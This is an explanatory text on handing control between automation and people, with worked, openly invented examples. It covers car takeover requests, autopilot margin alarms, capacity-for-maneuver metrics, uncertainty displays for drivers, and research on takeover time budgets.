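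The table does not show which events overlap. Human factors engineers use *operator event sequence diagrams* for this. Each participant has a column, time runs down the page, and arrows between the columns represent messages. Different symbols distinguish actions from decisions. A simplified diagram of the same takeover, from the request to the transfer, looks like this:

| Car | Message | Driver |
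|---|---|---|
| Drives and requests a takeover | Light and tone → | Watches the film |
| Drives | | Looks up and checks the road and mirrors |
| Drives | ← Hands on the wheel | Takes hold of the wheel |
| Drives and prepares to release control | "Press to take over" → | Reads the message |
| Drives and checks that the hands are still there | ← Button press | Presses the button |
| Releases the steering and speed | "You are driving" → | Drives |

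Designers can read across each row to check that exactly one party is driving, and follow the arrows to find messages that get no reply. The final message, "You are driving", gets no reply, so nothing confirms that the driver has read it. The designers could have the car check that the driver has begun to steer, and be ready to steer again if the driver has not.

The diagram also helps designers find delays. If the final message appears half a second after the car releases the steering, a car going 130 km/h travels 18 metres before the driver gets confirmation. The driver's column shows how much the driver has to do between messages. Here the driver looks up to check the traffic, then has to look away from the road again to read "Press to take over", so a spoken message might be better.

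### Do levels of automation help?

Many designers begin with a scale of automation instead of a list of dependencies. The best-known general scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 study of underwater robots, and its usual simplified form has ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. At the middle levels, the computer suggests an action, or carries one out unless the person vetoes it. At the highest level, the computer decides everything without involving the person.

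Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) object in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that such a scale mixes the separate functions of choosing an action, carrying it out and telling someone about it. A higher level also does not always give the machine more power. A computer that only lists options can determine the outcome if the person cannot see what it left out.

They also argue that a level describes a machine doing a particular task, not the machine itself. The cars in an earlier DARPA competition had to complete a set course by themselves, but that did not mean they could go out and buy groceries. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough. Sheridan and Verplank had written about a single decision, and Sheridan later remarked that people took the levels more seriously than expected.

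One of their criticisms applies directly to takeovers. At one level, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", which implies that the person is monitoring the computer and has some way to stop it. But the diagram for this level, which Johnson and colleagues adapted from the original, includes no stop function, so a designer could build everything in it and still leave the person unable to intervene.

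For these reasons, Johnson and colleagues see no clear use for levels except as labels. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) lists the idea that autonomy has clearly separated levels as a myth.

But labels are important in regulation and in communication with the public. A regulator has to decide whether a driver may watch a film, and a buyer has to know the answer. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 makes this clear much more quickly than a table of dependencies does. McDermott and colleagues use both approaches. They base their guide on themes such as observability and directability, but also want people to be able to switch between levels of autonomy.

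Johnson and colleagues also go too far when they claim that levels don't help designers. The lumberjack effect, though uncertain, gives a designer who moves a system up the scale a reason to test recovery again. But the designer can't work out from the scale which messages the system needs. Two level 3 cars could differ in every row of the roadworks table. It makes sense to use the level to define what the driver may do, and interdependence analysis to design the takeover.

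### The cost of coordination

Every message takes time and attention. In the roadworks example, the driver has to respond to the car three times before driving, and most people who buy such a car want to do less. The IHMC team also gave up part of its bandwidth score so that its operator could stay involved. DARPA had limited the data that teams could send, to encourage autonomous robots.

Common ground reduces the effort of coordinating. In a relay race, the incoming runner can shout a single word and the next runner knows to reach back for the baton. Designers can get some of this benefit by using the same few signals in every takeover, so that drivers learn what they mean. They can also leave out information that no step requires. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough observability, predictability and directability to support the relationships they have chosen, rather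 than as much as possible.

The National Academies' *Common Challenges and Breakthroughs* describes a discussion in which Bradshaw argued that people understand a machine's intentions better when they can observe more of its workings. The roboticist Manuela Veloso replied that a person may not need to monitor or understand a robot at all, as long as they trust it to ask for help when necessary.

Whether Veloso is right about a particular system depends on how well that system detects its own limits. If it detects nearly all of them early enough, constant updates are mostly a nuisance. Level 3 cars depend on this kind of detection, whereas the driver of a level 2 car cannot rely on getting a request to take over. Designers should therefore measure how often the system fails to detect its limits before they decide how little to show the person.

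### Is the machine really a teammate?

Charles Billings and Woods argued that people and machines differ so much in their ability to coordinate that designing teams of the two will always be difficult. For example, a colleague may notice a puzzled look and explain again in different words, while an ordinary car repeats the same message more loudly because it cannot detect that its driver is puzzled.

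People can also misjudge a machine if they treat it like a colleague. They often work out what a colleague is thinking by imagining what they would think in the same position, but this method works poorly for machines. A driver who sees a row of orange cones in bright sunshine may assume that the car has detected them too.

Klein and his colleagues accepted much of this. In 2004 they wrote that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully take part in the Basic Compact that people make with each other. They hoped that machines might one day manage a limited version, as a young child or a novice can be part of a team. AI agents that converse in ordinary language may have come closer since then, but a lane keeping system still cannot make commitments.

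Designers can use the Basic Compact without treating the car as a teammate, by turning each duty into a requirement they can test. For instance, the car must give notice before it disengages whenever it can detect the limit in advance, and it must confirm who is driving after every transfer. The word "teammate" is riskier in advertising than in a design meeting, because a driver who believes it may expect the car to warn of problems it cannot detect.

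## Showing that the automation is nearing its limit

The 747's crew could have used the minutes before their autopilot reached its limit if something had drawn their attention to how much control it had left. To prevent silent compensation, the automation has to show how hard it is working and how much capacity it has left, and it has to do so before anybody needs to take over. Designers have to choose what to measure and how to present it to someone who is busy with other things.

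### An invented example

Suppose an autopilot can turn the control wheel by up to 25° and is holding it at 10° to counter a small imbalance. Its designers have set an alarm at 20°, which is 80% of the limit. Then a fault develops and the correction starts to grow. These numbers are invented.

| Growth of the correction | Time to the limit | Time until the alarm | Time left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
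| 0.5° a minute | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 5° a minute | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

The alarm measures how much control the autopilot has used, but the crew need to know how much time they have left. A rate-based cue estimates this by dividing the remaining control by the rate at which the correction is growing. Suppose it sounds when the estimate is below ten minutes. With a slow fault, it sounds at 20°, like the fixed alarm. With a fast one, the estimate starts at only three minutes, so the cue can sound almost immediately and give the crew nearly three minutes instead of one.

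The rate is hard to measure. Suppose the wheel is steady, but the sensor's readings are off by up to 0.1° either way. Two readings taken a second apart can then differ by 0.2°, which looks like growth of 12° a minute. At that rate the remaining 15° would last only 75 seconds, so the cue would sound a false alarm. Comparing readings a minute apart cuts the error to 0.2° a minute, which raises the estimate to 75 minutes. The longer comparison delays the alarm, but with the fast fault it would still sound about 16 seconds after the growth began, leaving more than two and a half minutes.

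Real fluctuations are harder to deal with than sensor noise. If a gust makes the autopilot turn the wheel another 3° for a few seconds, the one-minute comparison shows growth of 3° a minute, and the estimate drops to four minutes. Designers can require the growth to persist before the alarm sounds, but the delay leaves the crew less time to respond. A rate-based cue also misses a correction that stays at 24°, even though the next gust could take it to the limit, so it makes sense to keep the fixed alarm as well.

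Data from the 747's flight recorder show roughly how much warning each alarm would have given. If the wheel moved steadily between the recorded points, it passed 80% of its 23° limit only about 40 seconds before reaching the limit. During the first minute and a half it turned at about 5° a minute, so the rate-based cue could have sounded about two minutes before the limit. But at 10:12:30 the estimated time left would have been just over three minutes, and the autopilot reached its limit 73 seconds later because the correction began to grow much faster. A countdown in minutes and seconds could therefore give a crew false confidence, and a rough indication such as "less than five minutes" might be safer.

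### Five kinds of cue

| Cue | What it measures | What the person perceives | How it annoys or goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-threshold alarm | Whether the correction has passed a set value | A sound or light that is either on or off | A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one leaves little time |
| Graded or likelihood alarm | How serious or how probable the problem is | Different colours, tones or words | People may learn to ignore the lower grades |
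| Continuous display | How much control is left now | A gauge or bar | It rarely annoys anyone, but people have to look at it |
| Trend cue | How fast the margin is shrinking | An arrow or a rough time to the limit | It flickers when the readings are noisy |
| Touch or sound cue | Any of the above | A vibration, or a tone that changes as the margin shrinks | It irritates people if it is constant, and they may stop noticing it |

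The control wheel was already a continuous display, and even Norman's forewarned second officer missed it. A gauge labelled "roll control left" would be easier to interpret than the wheel's angle, but a captain watching the airspeed could miss it too.

Sound and touch can reach people who are looking elsewhere. With the parking sensor that Norman mentioned, for example, the driver can judge the remaining distance without looking at a screen. Touch works only if the person is in contact with whatever vibrates, so a vibrating seat is better than a vibrating steering wheel for a driver whose hands are in their lap. Sound can fail when people have too much else to deal with, as the stall warning may have done on Air France 447.

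The invented autopilot could sensibly combine a gauge that is always visible, with an arrow that appears when the correction is growing, and a sound that plays only when time is short. The crew can check the gauge when they have a moment, and the sound is rare enough for them to take it seriously.

### False alarms and likelihood alarms

Most of an accurate alarm's warnings can still be false if the problem it detects is rare. Suppose 1 flight in 1,000 develops a dangerous drift. An alarm detects 99% of these and also sounds on 1% of normal flights. In 100,000 flights, it sounds 99 times for a real drift and 999 times on normal flights, so about ten in eleven alarms are false.

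*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites research suggesting that well over half the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. The paper distinguishes *compliance*, which means responding when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which means assuming that all is well when it is silent. A low alarm threshold tends to increase reliance and reduce compliance. People feel safe ignoring the raw data because the alarm misses so little, but they respond slowly to the alarm because it is usually wrong. A higher threshold has the opposite effect, so a designer cannot improve both just by changing the threshold.

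A *likelihood alarm* addresses this problem by giving different signals for weak and strong evidence. Suppose the alarm above gives a "warning" only when the evidence is strong. These warnings catch 80 of the 100 real drifts and are false on 10 flights, so nearly nine in ten are genuine and the crew can act on them immediately. Weaker evidence produces a "caution", which catches another 19 real drifts but also gives 989 false alarms, so the crew would have good reason to treat it as a prompt to look at the gauge.

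In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarms on people who were doing two tasks at once. The main task was tracking, and the other was deciding whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or from ordinary variation. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. The researchers found that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their load.

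This is encouraging for a busy cockpit, but the participants did not have to take control of anything. In the invented example, only about 2% of cautions are genuine, so a crew might soon stop looking at the gauge. Designers should make the check quick and measure whether people still do it after months of false cautions.

### Capacity for maneuver

*Capacity for maneuver* is how much control an actuator or agent has left before it reaches its limit. The idea comes from Woods and his colleagues. Woods applies it to agents of every kind and argues that they become less brittle if they adapt before they run out of capacity. A crew that is already handling several alarms may have little capacity left, even if the aircraft has plenty.

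Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, turned the idea into a formula for aircraft controls. They start with the share of each actuator's range that is still unused:

$$c_i(t) = 1 - \frac{\lvert u_i(t)\rvert}{u_{\max,i}}$$

They then combine these shares into a single score for the period after a failure:

$$\mathrm{CfM} = \frac{\mathrm{CfM}^R}{\mathrm{CfM}_d}, \qquad \mathrm{CfM}^R = \mathrm{rms}\Big(\min_i c_i(t)\Big)\Big|_{t_a}^{T}, \qquad \mathrm{CfM}_d = \max_i\,(\delta\, u_{\max,i})$$

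| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $u_i(t)$ | Control input of actuator $i$ at time $t$, such as the angle of a control surface |
| $u_{\max,i}$ | The largest input that actuator $i$ can produce |
| $c_i(t)$ | Unused share of that actuator's range, from 1 (unused) to 0 (at its limit) |
| $\min_i$ | The lowest value among the actuators, so the one closest to its limit counts |
| rms | Root mean square: square the values, average them, and take the square root |
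| $t_a$ and $T$ | The time of the failure and the end of the simulation |
| $\mathrm{CfM}^R$ | The capacity that remained over that period |
| $\delta$ | The share of the range that the designers want to keep as a buffer, 0.25 in the experiments |
| $\max_i$ | The largest value among the actuators |
| $\mathrm{CfM}_d$ | The desired capacity |

The invented autopilot at 10° has 60% of its range left, so $c$ is 0.6. If the control is scaled so that its limit is 1, the desired capacity is 0.25, and an autopilot that stayed at 10° throughout would score 0.6 ÷ 0.25 = 2.4. If it stayed at 20°, it would score 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8. A score below 1 means the control is typically inside the buffer, and a score of 0 means it is always at its limit.

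The score is better for grading a whole flight than for warning a pilot, because averaging hides short periods with no margin. An aircraft that spent a tenth of the time at its limit and the rest with 60% of its range left would have a $\mathrm{CfM}^R$ of 0.57, hardly lower than the 0.60 it would have had with 60% left throughout. A cockpit gauge should therefore show the current value of $c$ for the actuator closest to its limit.

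### Handing control to the pilot

Eraslan and colleagues used capacity for maneuver in two schemes. In one, the autopilot flies until a failure occurs, and then the pilot takes over. This is *traded control*, because one party controls at a time. The designer must decide when to alert the pilot.

Their trigger works much like the rate-based cue in the invented example. It measures how fast the remaining capacity is changing, subtracts the average rate in normal flight, and divides the result by three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rate normally varies. A filter smooths this value, and the trigger fires when it reaches 1 or -1. Without smoothing, even a limit of three standard deviations can produce many false alarms. If the rate followed a bell curve and the system took ten independent readings a second, the readings would exceed the limit between one and two times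 a minute in normal flight.

The abstract of the published version, *Shared control between pilots and autopilots* (2020), describes a handover when capacity drops below a threshold. A designer who followed the abstract would build a fixed-threshold alarm, with the same weakness as the 80% alarm above.

Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, sat at a laptop with a joystick. They watched an autopilot keep a blue ball, which represented the aircraft's nose, inside a circle that moved up and down. Then the simulated aircraft suddenly began to respond more sluggishly and with a delay of 0.2 seconds. A sound signaled them to take over, either immediately, when the trigger fired, or late. The researchers also simulated the autopilot continuing alone.

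| Timing of the sound | Delay after the failure | Tracking error | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 seconds | 354 | 82 |
| Capacity trigger | 1.1 seconds | 348 | 26 |
| Late | 5.5 seconds | 383 | 216 |
| No takeover (simulated) | None | 478 | Not reported |

Tracking error is how far the ball strayed from the circle, and disturbance is how much this error rose from the ten seconds before the failure to the ten seconds after it. Lower is better for both.

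Taking over was clearly better than leaving this autopilot in control. The evidence for the trigger is weaker. Tracking error with the trigger was almost the same as with an immediate sound, and the difference was well within measurement uncertainty. Disturbance was much lower with the trigger, but the researchers measured it over the ten seconds after the failure, not after the transfer. In the late condition, people took over after about 6.6 seconds, so most of that period shows the autopilot flying badly rather than the person making a rough start.

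Three people, again including one pilot, repeated the test with a milder failure. The trigger fired after 6.2 seconds, and the late sound came after 10. Disturbance was 203 with the trigger, 209 with an immediate sound and 196 with a late one, so the trigger no longer had a large advantage. With only three people, this may be due to chance. The researchers also calibrated the trigger separately for each of the two scenarios, but a real aircraft needs settings that work for failures nobody has anticipated.

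The participants had no display of the remaining capacity. They heard a sound and pressed a button about a second later to take over. The experiment therefore tests when to sound an alarm, and does not show whether pilots can read the remaining capacity from a display and decide for themselves when to take over.

In these results, the autopilot flying by itself had the highest capacity for maneuver but the worst tracking error, because it did not use the controls enough to deal with the failure. A gauge showing only that capacity would have looked reassuring, so the crew also need to see how well the aircraft is following its commands. The exact capacity scores are hard to interpret. With a buffer of 0.25, even an aircraft that never moved its controls should score no more than 4, but the reported scores for this experiment run from about 7 to 9.

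### Advising an autopilot that keeps flying

In the other scheme, the pilot supervises and the autopilot stays in control throughout. This autopilot is adaptive, meaning it adjusts itself when the aircraft changes. The pilot sets a number, μ, that determines how strongly the autopilot avoids the buffer near its limit.

With a limit of 25° and a buffer of a quarter of that, the buffer begins at 18.75°. Suppose the autopilot calculates that it needs 24°. If μ is 0, it uses the full 24°. If μ is 1, it moves halfway back to the edge of the buffer, to 21.4°. If μ is 20, it uses 19°. A higher μ preserves more capacity for the next problem, but the aircraft follows its commands less closely. Eraslan and colleagues call this *graceful command degradation*. A crew might reasonably accept a slower climb to avoid reaching the limit.

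Ten people from the previous experiment tried this with a simulated F-16 fighter. They used the joystick's lever to set μ between 1 and 20. This time the screen showed the remaining capacity, with a line marking the buffer, along with the altitude and the amount of command degradation. Two failures cut the effectiveness of the controls to 20% of normal and then to 15%. A sound and a coloured line signalled each failure and its severity.

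The researchers compared the supervised autopilot with three autopilots working alone. It had an average capacity score of 1.21, against 0.92 for an ordinary adaptive autopilot, 0.84 for an optimal controller and 0.81 for an autopilot with μ fixed at 50. It also followed the commanded altitude and speed more closely. Command degradation was about 14 times as large with the fixed μ.

It is unclear how much the participants contributed. In training, the researchers showed them the best setting for each single failure, and during the test the colours showed how severe each failure was. A simple program that chose μ from the announced severity might have done as well, although the participants also had to learn that the best settings changed when failures combined. The fixed setting of 50 was outside the range available to the participants, so the experiment does not show whether a well-chosen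 fixed setting would have matched them.

The scheme also has an alert pilot estimate how badly the controls are damaged, but in the experiment the computer supplied this estimate, with a deliberate error of 0.2. When the researchers reran the simulations with the same settings of μ but without the estimate, the capacity score fell only from 1.21 to 1.16. The participants' settings therefore worked well without the estimate, but the experiment did not test whether a pilot can judge the damage.

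The supervisory scheme avoids an abrupt transfer, so it is attractive when the autopilot can still fly and needs only a change of priorities. But it is demanding for the pilot, who has to understand a trade-off between two abstract quantities during an emergency. Eraslan and colleagues describe their work as a first step and call for larger studies in realistic simulators, with pilots of varying experience.

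### Showing what happens next

A margin gauge would not help a crew that had entered the wrong route, as in many of Trippe and Mauro's reports, because the autopilot can follow a wrong route while staying well within its limits. A different display could use the current settings to calculate the aircraft's path over the next five minutes, then draw it and mark each point where the automation will change mode. The crew could compare this with what they intend and correct the settings before the aircraft turns.

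The forecast has to account for conditions that change along the way. An aircraft that slows during a descent will not follow the path its present speed suggests, and a predicted path line that ignores this could mislead the crew about whether they will meet an altitude restriction. For a planned sequence such as an approach, the display could also show the latest time each remaining action will still work.

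A modern aircraft has several automated systems, so the crew also need to know how the systems' next actions fit together. Woods proposes *What's Next diagrams*, which show what each software agent will do, given everything else that is happening. In one demonstration version, both axes show time and the present moves along a diagonal line. Woods thinks people need such a view to keep pace when events speed up.

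The Turkish Airlines crash near Amsterdam shows why this could be useful. The throttle's and the autopilot's actions could each look normal on separate displays. A combined forecast might have shown, while there was still time to add thrust, that the engines would stay at idle and the speed would fall below a safe value before the plane reached the runway. The forecast would have needed to calculate this combined effect, because two lists of planned actions would leave the crew to work it out themselves.

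Ohio State University's *Alicia Fernandes presented about the use of MBSE for AAM* describes the diagram as a visualisation that helps designers and analysts judge whether a design gives people enough support. This may be its most practical use for now. Woods acknowledges that people have built only custom examples and lack tools that work for large systems, and he reports no test in which crews used the diagram during a takeover. A design team can still draw one by hand for a few dangerous scenarios and look for moments when two systems are about to work against each other.

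### Showing uncertainty to drivers

In cars, automation is often limited by what the system can recognise rather than how far it can steer. Some researchers have therefore tried showing drivers how confident the system is. *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) describes ways to do this, including percentages, bar graphs, rows of icons and gauges. A machine can also show uncertainty by hesitating, as a person might.

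The effects on drivers are mixed. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites a study in which a simple human-like symbol increased situation awareness and trust. Helldin and colleagues used abstract bars and found that drivers took control sooner but trusted the automation less. *Uncertainty on Display* cites evidence that showing low confidence reduces trust and makes a system less usable, and that drivers interviewed about such displays had polarised opinions.

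Lower trust is the right response to a system that is performing poorly, though a carmaker may see it as a failure. An average trust score cannot show whether drivers trust the car more when it is performing well and less when it is not. A better test would vary how well the car performs and check whether trust changes with it. Drivers in Helldin's study took over earlier, and that result is more directly useful to a designer, provided that drivers do not also start taking over when the car is performing well.

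The display also has to show what the uncertainty is about. A bar at 60% could mean that the camera is losing the lane markings or that it cannot identify something beside the road, and the driver should respond differently to each. One solution is to show the uncertainty on the windscreen, next to whatever is causing it in the driver's view. But drivers can have too much information. The 2026 paper cites a study in which showing the car's own planned path increased trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased cognitive load.

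Before designing a display of the automation's confidence, engineers should check that the confidence values are accurate. If a car displays 90% on a thousand occasions, it should be right on about 900 of them. Engineers need to check this separately for rain, darkness and roadworks, since values that are accurate on average could be far too high in the conditions where drivers most need them.

### Limits the system cannot detect

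None of these cues works if the system cannot detect that it is outside its competence. Woods traces this concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine acts correctly according to its model but cannot detect that the model no longer matches the world.

Suppose a road crew has moved a lane but left the old markings in place, and an automated car follows them towards a barrier. The old lane is straight, so the car barely has to steer and its steering margin is almost full. The paint is clear, so the car's confidence in its lane position is high. Neither reading is changing, so a trend cue gives no warning. All three indicators look normal to the driver until the car reaches the barrier.

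A display of the planned path could still help here, because it shows the car's model of the road rather than its estimate of its own reliability. A driver who is looking ahead can see that the path leads through the cones. Designers of level 2 cars should therefore show which lane the car is following, even when the system estimates high reliability. The display doesn't help a level 3 driver who is watching a film.

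The car then needs an independent check, such as comparing the camera's lane with a map or with the paths of the vehicles in front. On Air France 447, the computers made this kind of check and detected that the measured speeds disagreed. But a check can fail if its sources share a weakness. Ice could block several speed probes in the same way, and the car in front could be following the same old lane marking. If designers cannot find a reliable check for a hazard, they have to assume it will arrive without warning. They can keep the system off roads where the hazard is likely, or require the driver to watch the road.

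## Asking the person to take over: timing and signals

When a car detects that it is approaching a limit of what it can handle, it can ask the driver to take over. Its designers have to decide how early it should ask, and what the driver will see, hear or feel. Both decisions depend on how long drivers need to take over. Researchers have measured this time in more than a hundred experiments. Their results differ widely, partly because they did not all stop timing at the same point.

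### From the request to stable control

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 km/h when its sensors detect a crashed vehicle in its lane, 194 metres ahead. It immediately sounds a tone to ask the driver to take over. At that speed, it will reach the crash in 7 seconds. Those 7 seconds are the *time budget*, the time between a takeover request and the moment the car reaches the hazard or the system's limit. The *takeover time* is how long the driver needs to respond.

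The budget depends on the car's speed and on how far ahead it can detect the problem. A car that detects the crash from 250 metres away has 9 seconds at 100 km/h but less than 7 at 130 km/h. The takeover time depends on the driver and the situation. The *buffer* is the time left in the budget when the driver responds, and the driver has to complete the manoeuvre within it.

The table follows one invented driver, assuming that the car keeps its speed throughout.

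| Event | Time after the request | Distance to the crash | What it shows about the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First glance away from the film | 0.7 s | 175 m | Has noticed the signal |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.6 s | 150 m | Can steer, but may not know where to |
| First deliberate input | 2.5 s | 125 m | Has begun to act, rightly or wrongly |
| Stable in the next lane | 5.5 s | 42 m | Has avoided the crash and regained control |

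A researcher could truthfully report that this takeover took 0.7, 1.6, 2.5 or 5.5 seconds, depending on how they define takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and measured the time until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) counts only the first conscious input, which researchers usually identify by a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal position above 10%.

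Liang and her co-authors preferred to measure when the driver's input passed a threshold, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees, rather than when the driver's hands were on the wheel. Earlier experiments had found that drivers get their hands and feet ready in about the same time whatever the situation, so a designer who measures only hands on the wheel could miss the effect of heavy traffic. But passing this threshold doesn't show that the input was conscious, since a startled driver may turn the wheel that far before understanding the situation.

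The danger can also keep growing after the driver's first input. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using level 2 systems on real roads. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the assistance disengaged. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit that vehicle if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

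This means that a time budget has to include time for the manoeuvre to take effect. It doesn't show that the takeovers made things more dangerous, because the cars were already closing in and brakes take time to work. Many of these drivers also took over without being asked.

### How long drivers take

The average takeover times in Zhang's meta-analysis range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The tasks varied widely. In one experiment, people took 0.87 seconds to brake when a red stop sign appeared. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took over after 19.8 seconds on average. They could presumably have done it much sooner, so takeover time depends on both how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to.

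Zhang and colleagues studied what affects takeover time by comparing conditions within each experiment, comparing experiments with each other, and fitting a statistical model that combined both comparisons. In all three analyses, drivers responded faster when the situation was more urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they had been holding a device or doing something visual.

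Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles from 2010 to 2025, six of them earlier reviews. They didn't pool the results again, but their examples show how large some of the effects are. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation changed these averages by less than 0.4 seconds in either direction, perhaps because it left the drivers' eyes free.

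The evidence on age is mixed. Körber's study found that older drivers took over about as fast as younger ones, but in another study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger ones. Zhang's meta-analysis found no consistent effect. Carmakers therefore have little reason to give every driver over 65 more time to take over, though some may need it.

Repetition makes published takeover times hard to apply to everyday driving. In many experiments, each person does a practice drive and then several takeovers in an hour. The owner of a new car may get their first request after weeks of uneventful driving, and will probably respond more slowly than the published averages.

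Results from real roads can also be misleading. The review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The combined mean is 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from Zhang's meta-analysis. Manufacturers' test drivers are probably trained and watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner who is watching a film would take over.

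### Why an average is a poor basis for a time budget

Takeover times are usually skewed to the right, with most drivers responding within a few seconds and a few taking much longer. The time allowed for a takeover has to be long enough for these slow drivers too. Martens and Zhang (2020), presenting the meta-analysis in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warned that its data were averages, that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

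The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose takeover times are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 0.5. If the budget is $B$ seconds and the manoeuvre takes $M$ seconds, the share of drivers who are too late is

$$P(\text{too late}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln\big((B-M)/2.5\big)}{0.5}\right)$$

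where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With a budget of 7 seconds and no allowance for the manoeuvre, the value in brackets is 2.06, and about 2% of drivers are too late. If the manoeuvre needs 3 seconds, drivers have to respond within 4. The value drops to 0.94, and about 17% are too late.

| Time budget | Distance at 100 km/h | Too late, if the manoeuvre needs 3 seconds |
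|---|---|---|
| 5.8 s | 162 m | 40% |
| 7 s | 194 m | 17% |
| 10 s | 278 m | 2% |
| 12 s | 333 m | 0.5% |
| 15 s | 417 m | 0.1% |

The first row shows the time budget a designer would get by adding the average takeover time, 2.8 seconds in this example, to the 3 seconds needed for the manoeuvre. That is too short for two in five drivers. The median driver would still have about 0.3 seconds to spare, so a test with a few alert people might not reveal the problem.

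The assumed spread is plausible. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median, and in this example it is 1.13 times. But the last rows depend on the shape of the distribution's far end, which small experiments can't measure well.

Averaging across different situations hides even more. If heavy traffic slows all drivers by the same proportion as it slowed Körber's young drivers, the median rises to 3.4 seconds, and the share of drivers who are too late with a 7-second budget rises from 17% to about 37%. The manoeuvre may also take longer because the driver has to wait for a gap.

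### What researchers recommend

Experiments with distracted drivers commonly give them 7 seconds to take over, but researchers have recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds. They disagree partly because they have different goals. One research group judged 10 seconds acceptable because it was both safe and efficient, while another found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds over 15.

Much of it also comes from the budgets researchers chose to test. Liang's review lists eleven studies as examples, and nine of these compared several budgets. Six of the nine recommended the longest budget they tested. Researchers who test 4 and 7 seconds and recommend 7 have shown that 7 is better than 4, but 10 might have been better still. It is safer to treat such recommendations as minimums.

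Drivers who are given more time to take over also use some of it before responding. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers took 2.10 seconds to respond when they had 5 seconds and 2.89 seconds when they had 7, so the longer time budget still left them about 1.2 seconds more after responding. A longer budget thus tends to slow the response but improve the manoeuvre, and a designer who tried only to minimise takeover time would choose too short a budget.

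A request to take over may come too early. Liang and her co-authors sketch an upside-down U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows and then slowly get worse. They drew the curve from a qualitative reading of the literature and did not fit it to data. The decline is mainly in comfort and efficiency, since they expect safety to level off. Still, a driver who looks up and sees an empty road may mistake an early request for a false alarm and go back to watching a film.

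### Adjusting the time to the driver

If drivers need different amounts of time, the car could predict how long each takeover will take and add a buffer. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tried to work out how long the buffer should be.

In one experiment, 57 people aged 18 to 72 used a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the driver did a memory task, which involved following a blue box around a screen and pressing a button when its position matched an earlier one. Seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash ahead, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen. The driver then had to change lanes, pass the crash and return. Each person did this nine times, once for every combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 and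 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three difficulty levels of the memory task.

The researchers report a test statistic, H, for each effect. The percentages below are rough effect sizes calculated from H, assuming that each test included all 513 takeovers. Each percentage is the share of the variation in ranked results that is associated with traffic or with the task.

| Measure | Effect of traffic | Effect of the memory task |
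|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking | H = 156.0 (30%) | Not significant |
| Perceived risk | H = 50.5 (10%) | H = 11.1 (2%) |
| Satisfaction with own performance | H = 40.4 (8%) | H = 6.6 (1%) |
| Shortest time to collision | H = 31.3 (6%) | H = 18.3 (4%) |
| Largest steering angle | H = 24.3 (5%) | Not significant |
| Feeling of having enough time | H = 21.2 (4%) | Not significant |

Heavier traffic made the takeovers worse on every measure, and the task had much less effect. The statistical test assumes the takeovers were independent, but each driver contributed nine, so the weaker results are less certain than they look.

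None of the drivers crashed, although the illustrative calculation would have had 17% of them taking over too late. These drivers had practised, expected a request within a minute and could brake as well as steer. The calculation is a way to compare time budgets and should not be used to forecast collisions.

Liang and colleagues concluded that buffers of 5 to 6 seconds were best. But everyone had a budget of 7 seconds, so only drivers who responded within 1 to 2 seconds had a buffer that long. These fast responders did well, perhaps because they were more alert. The study didn't test whether slower drivers would have done as well with more time, or whether a budget beyond 7 seconds would have helped.

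They also asked drivers how much more or less time they would have liked. The answers fitted a straight line well, with a preferred time budget of 0.86 times the takeover time plus 6.14 seconds. A driver who took 2.5 seconds would want about 8.3 seconds. The researchers proposed a simpler rule, which adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to 3 seconds and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. Oddly, this rule gives 9.25 seconds to a driver with a predicted time of 2.9 seconds, but only 8.40 to a slower driver with a predicted time of 3.1. The straight line avoids this, giving them 8.6 and 8.8 seconds.

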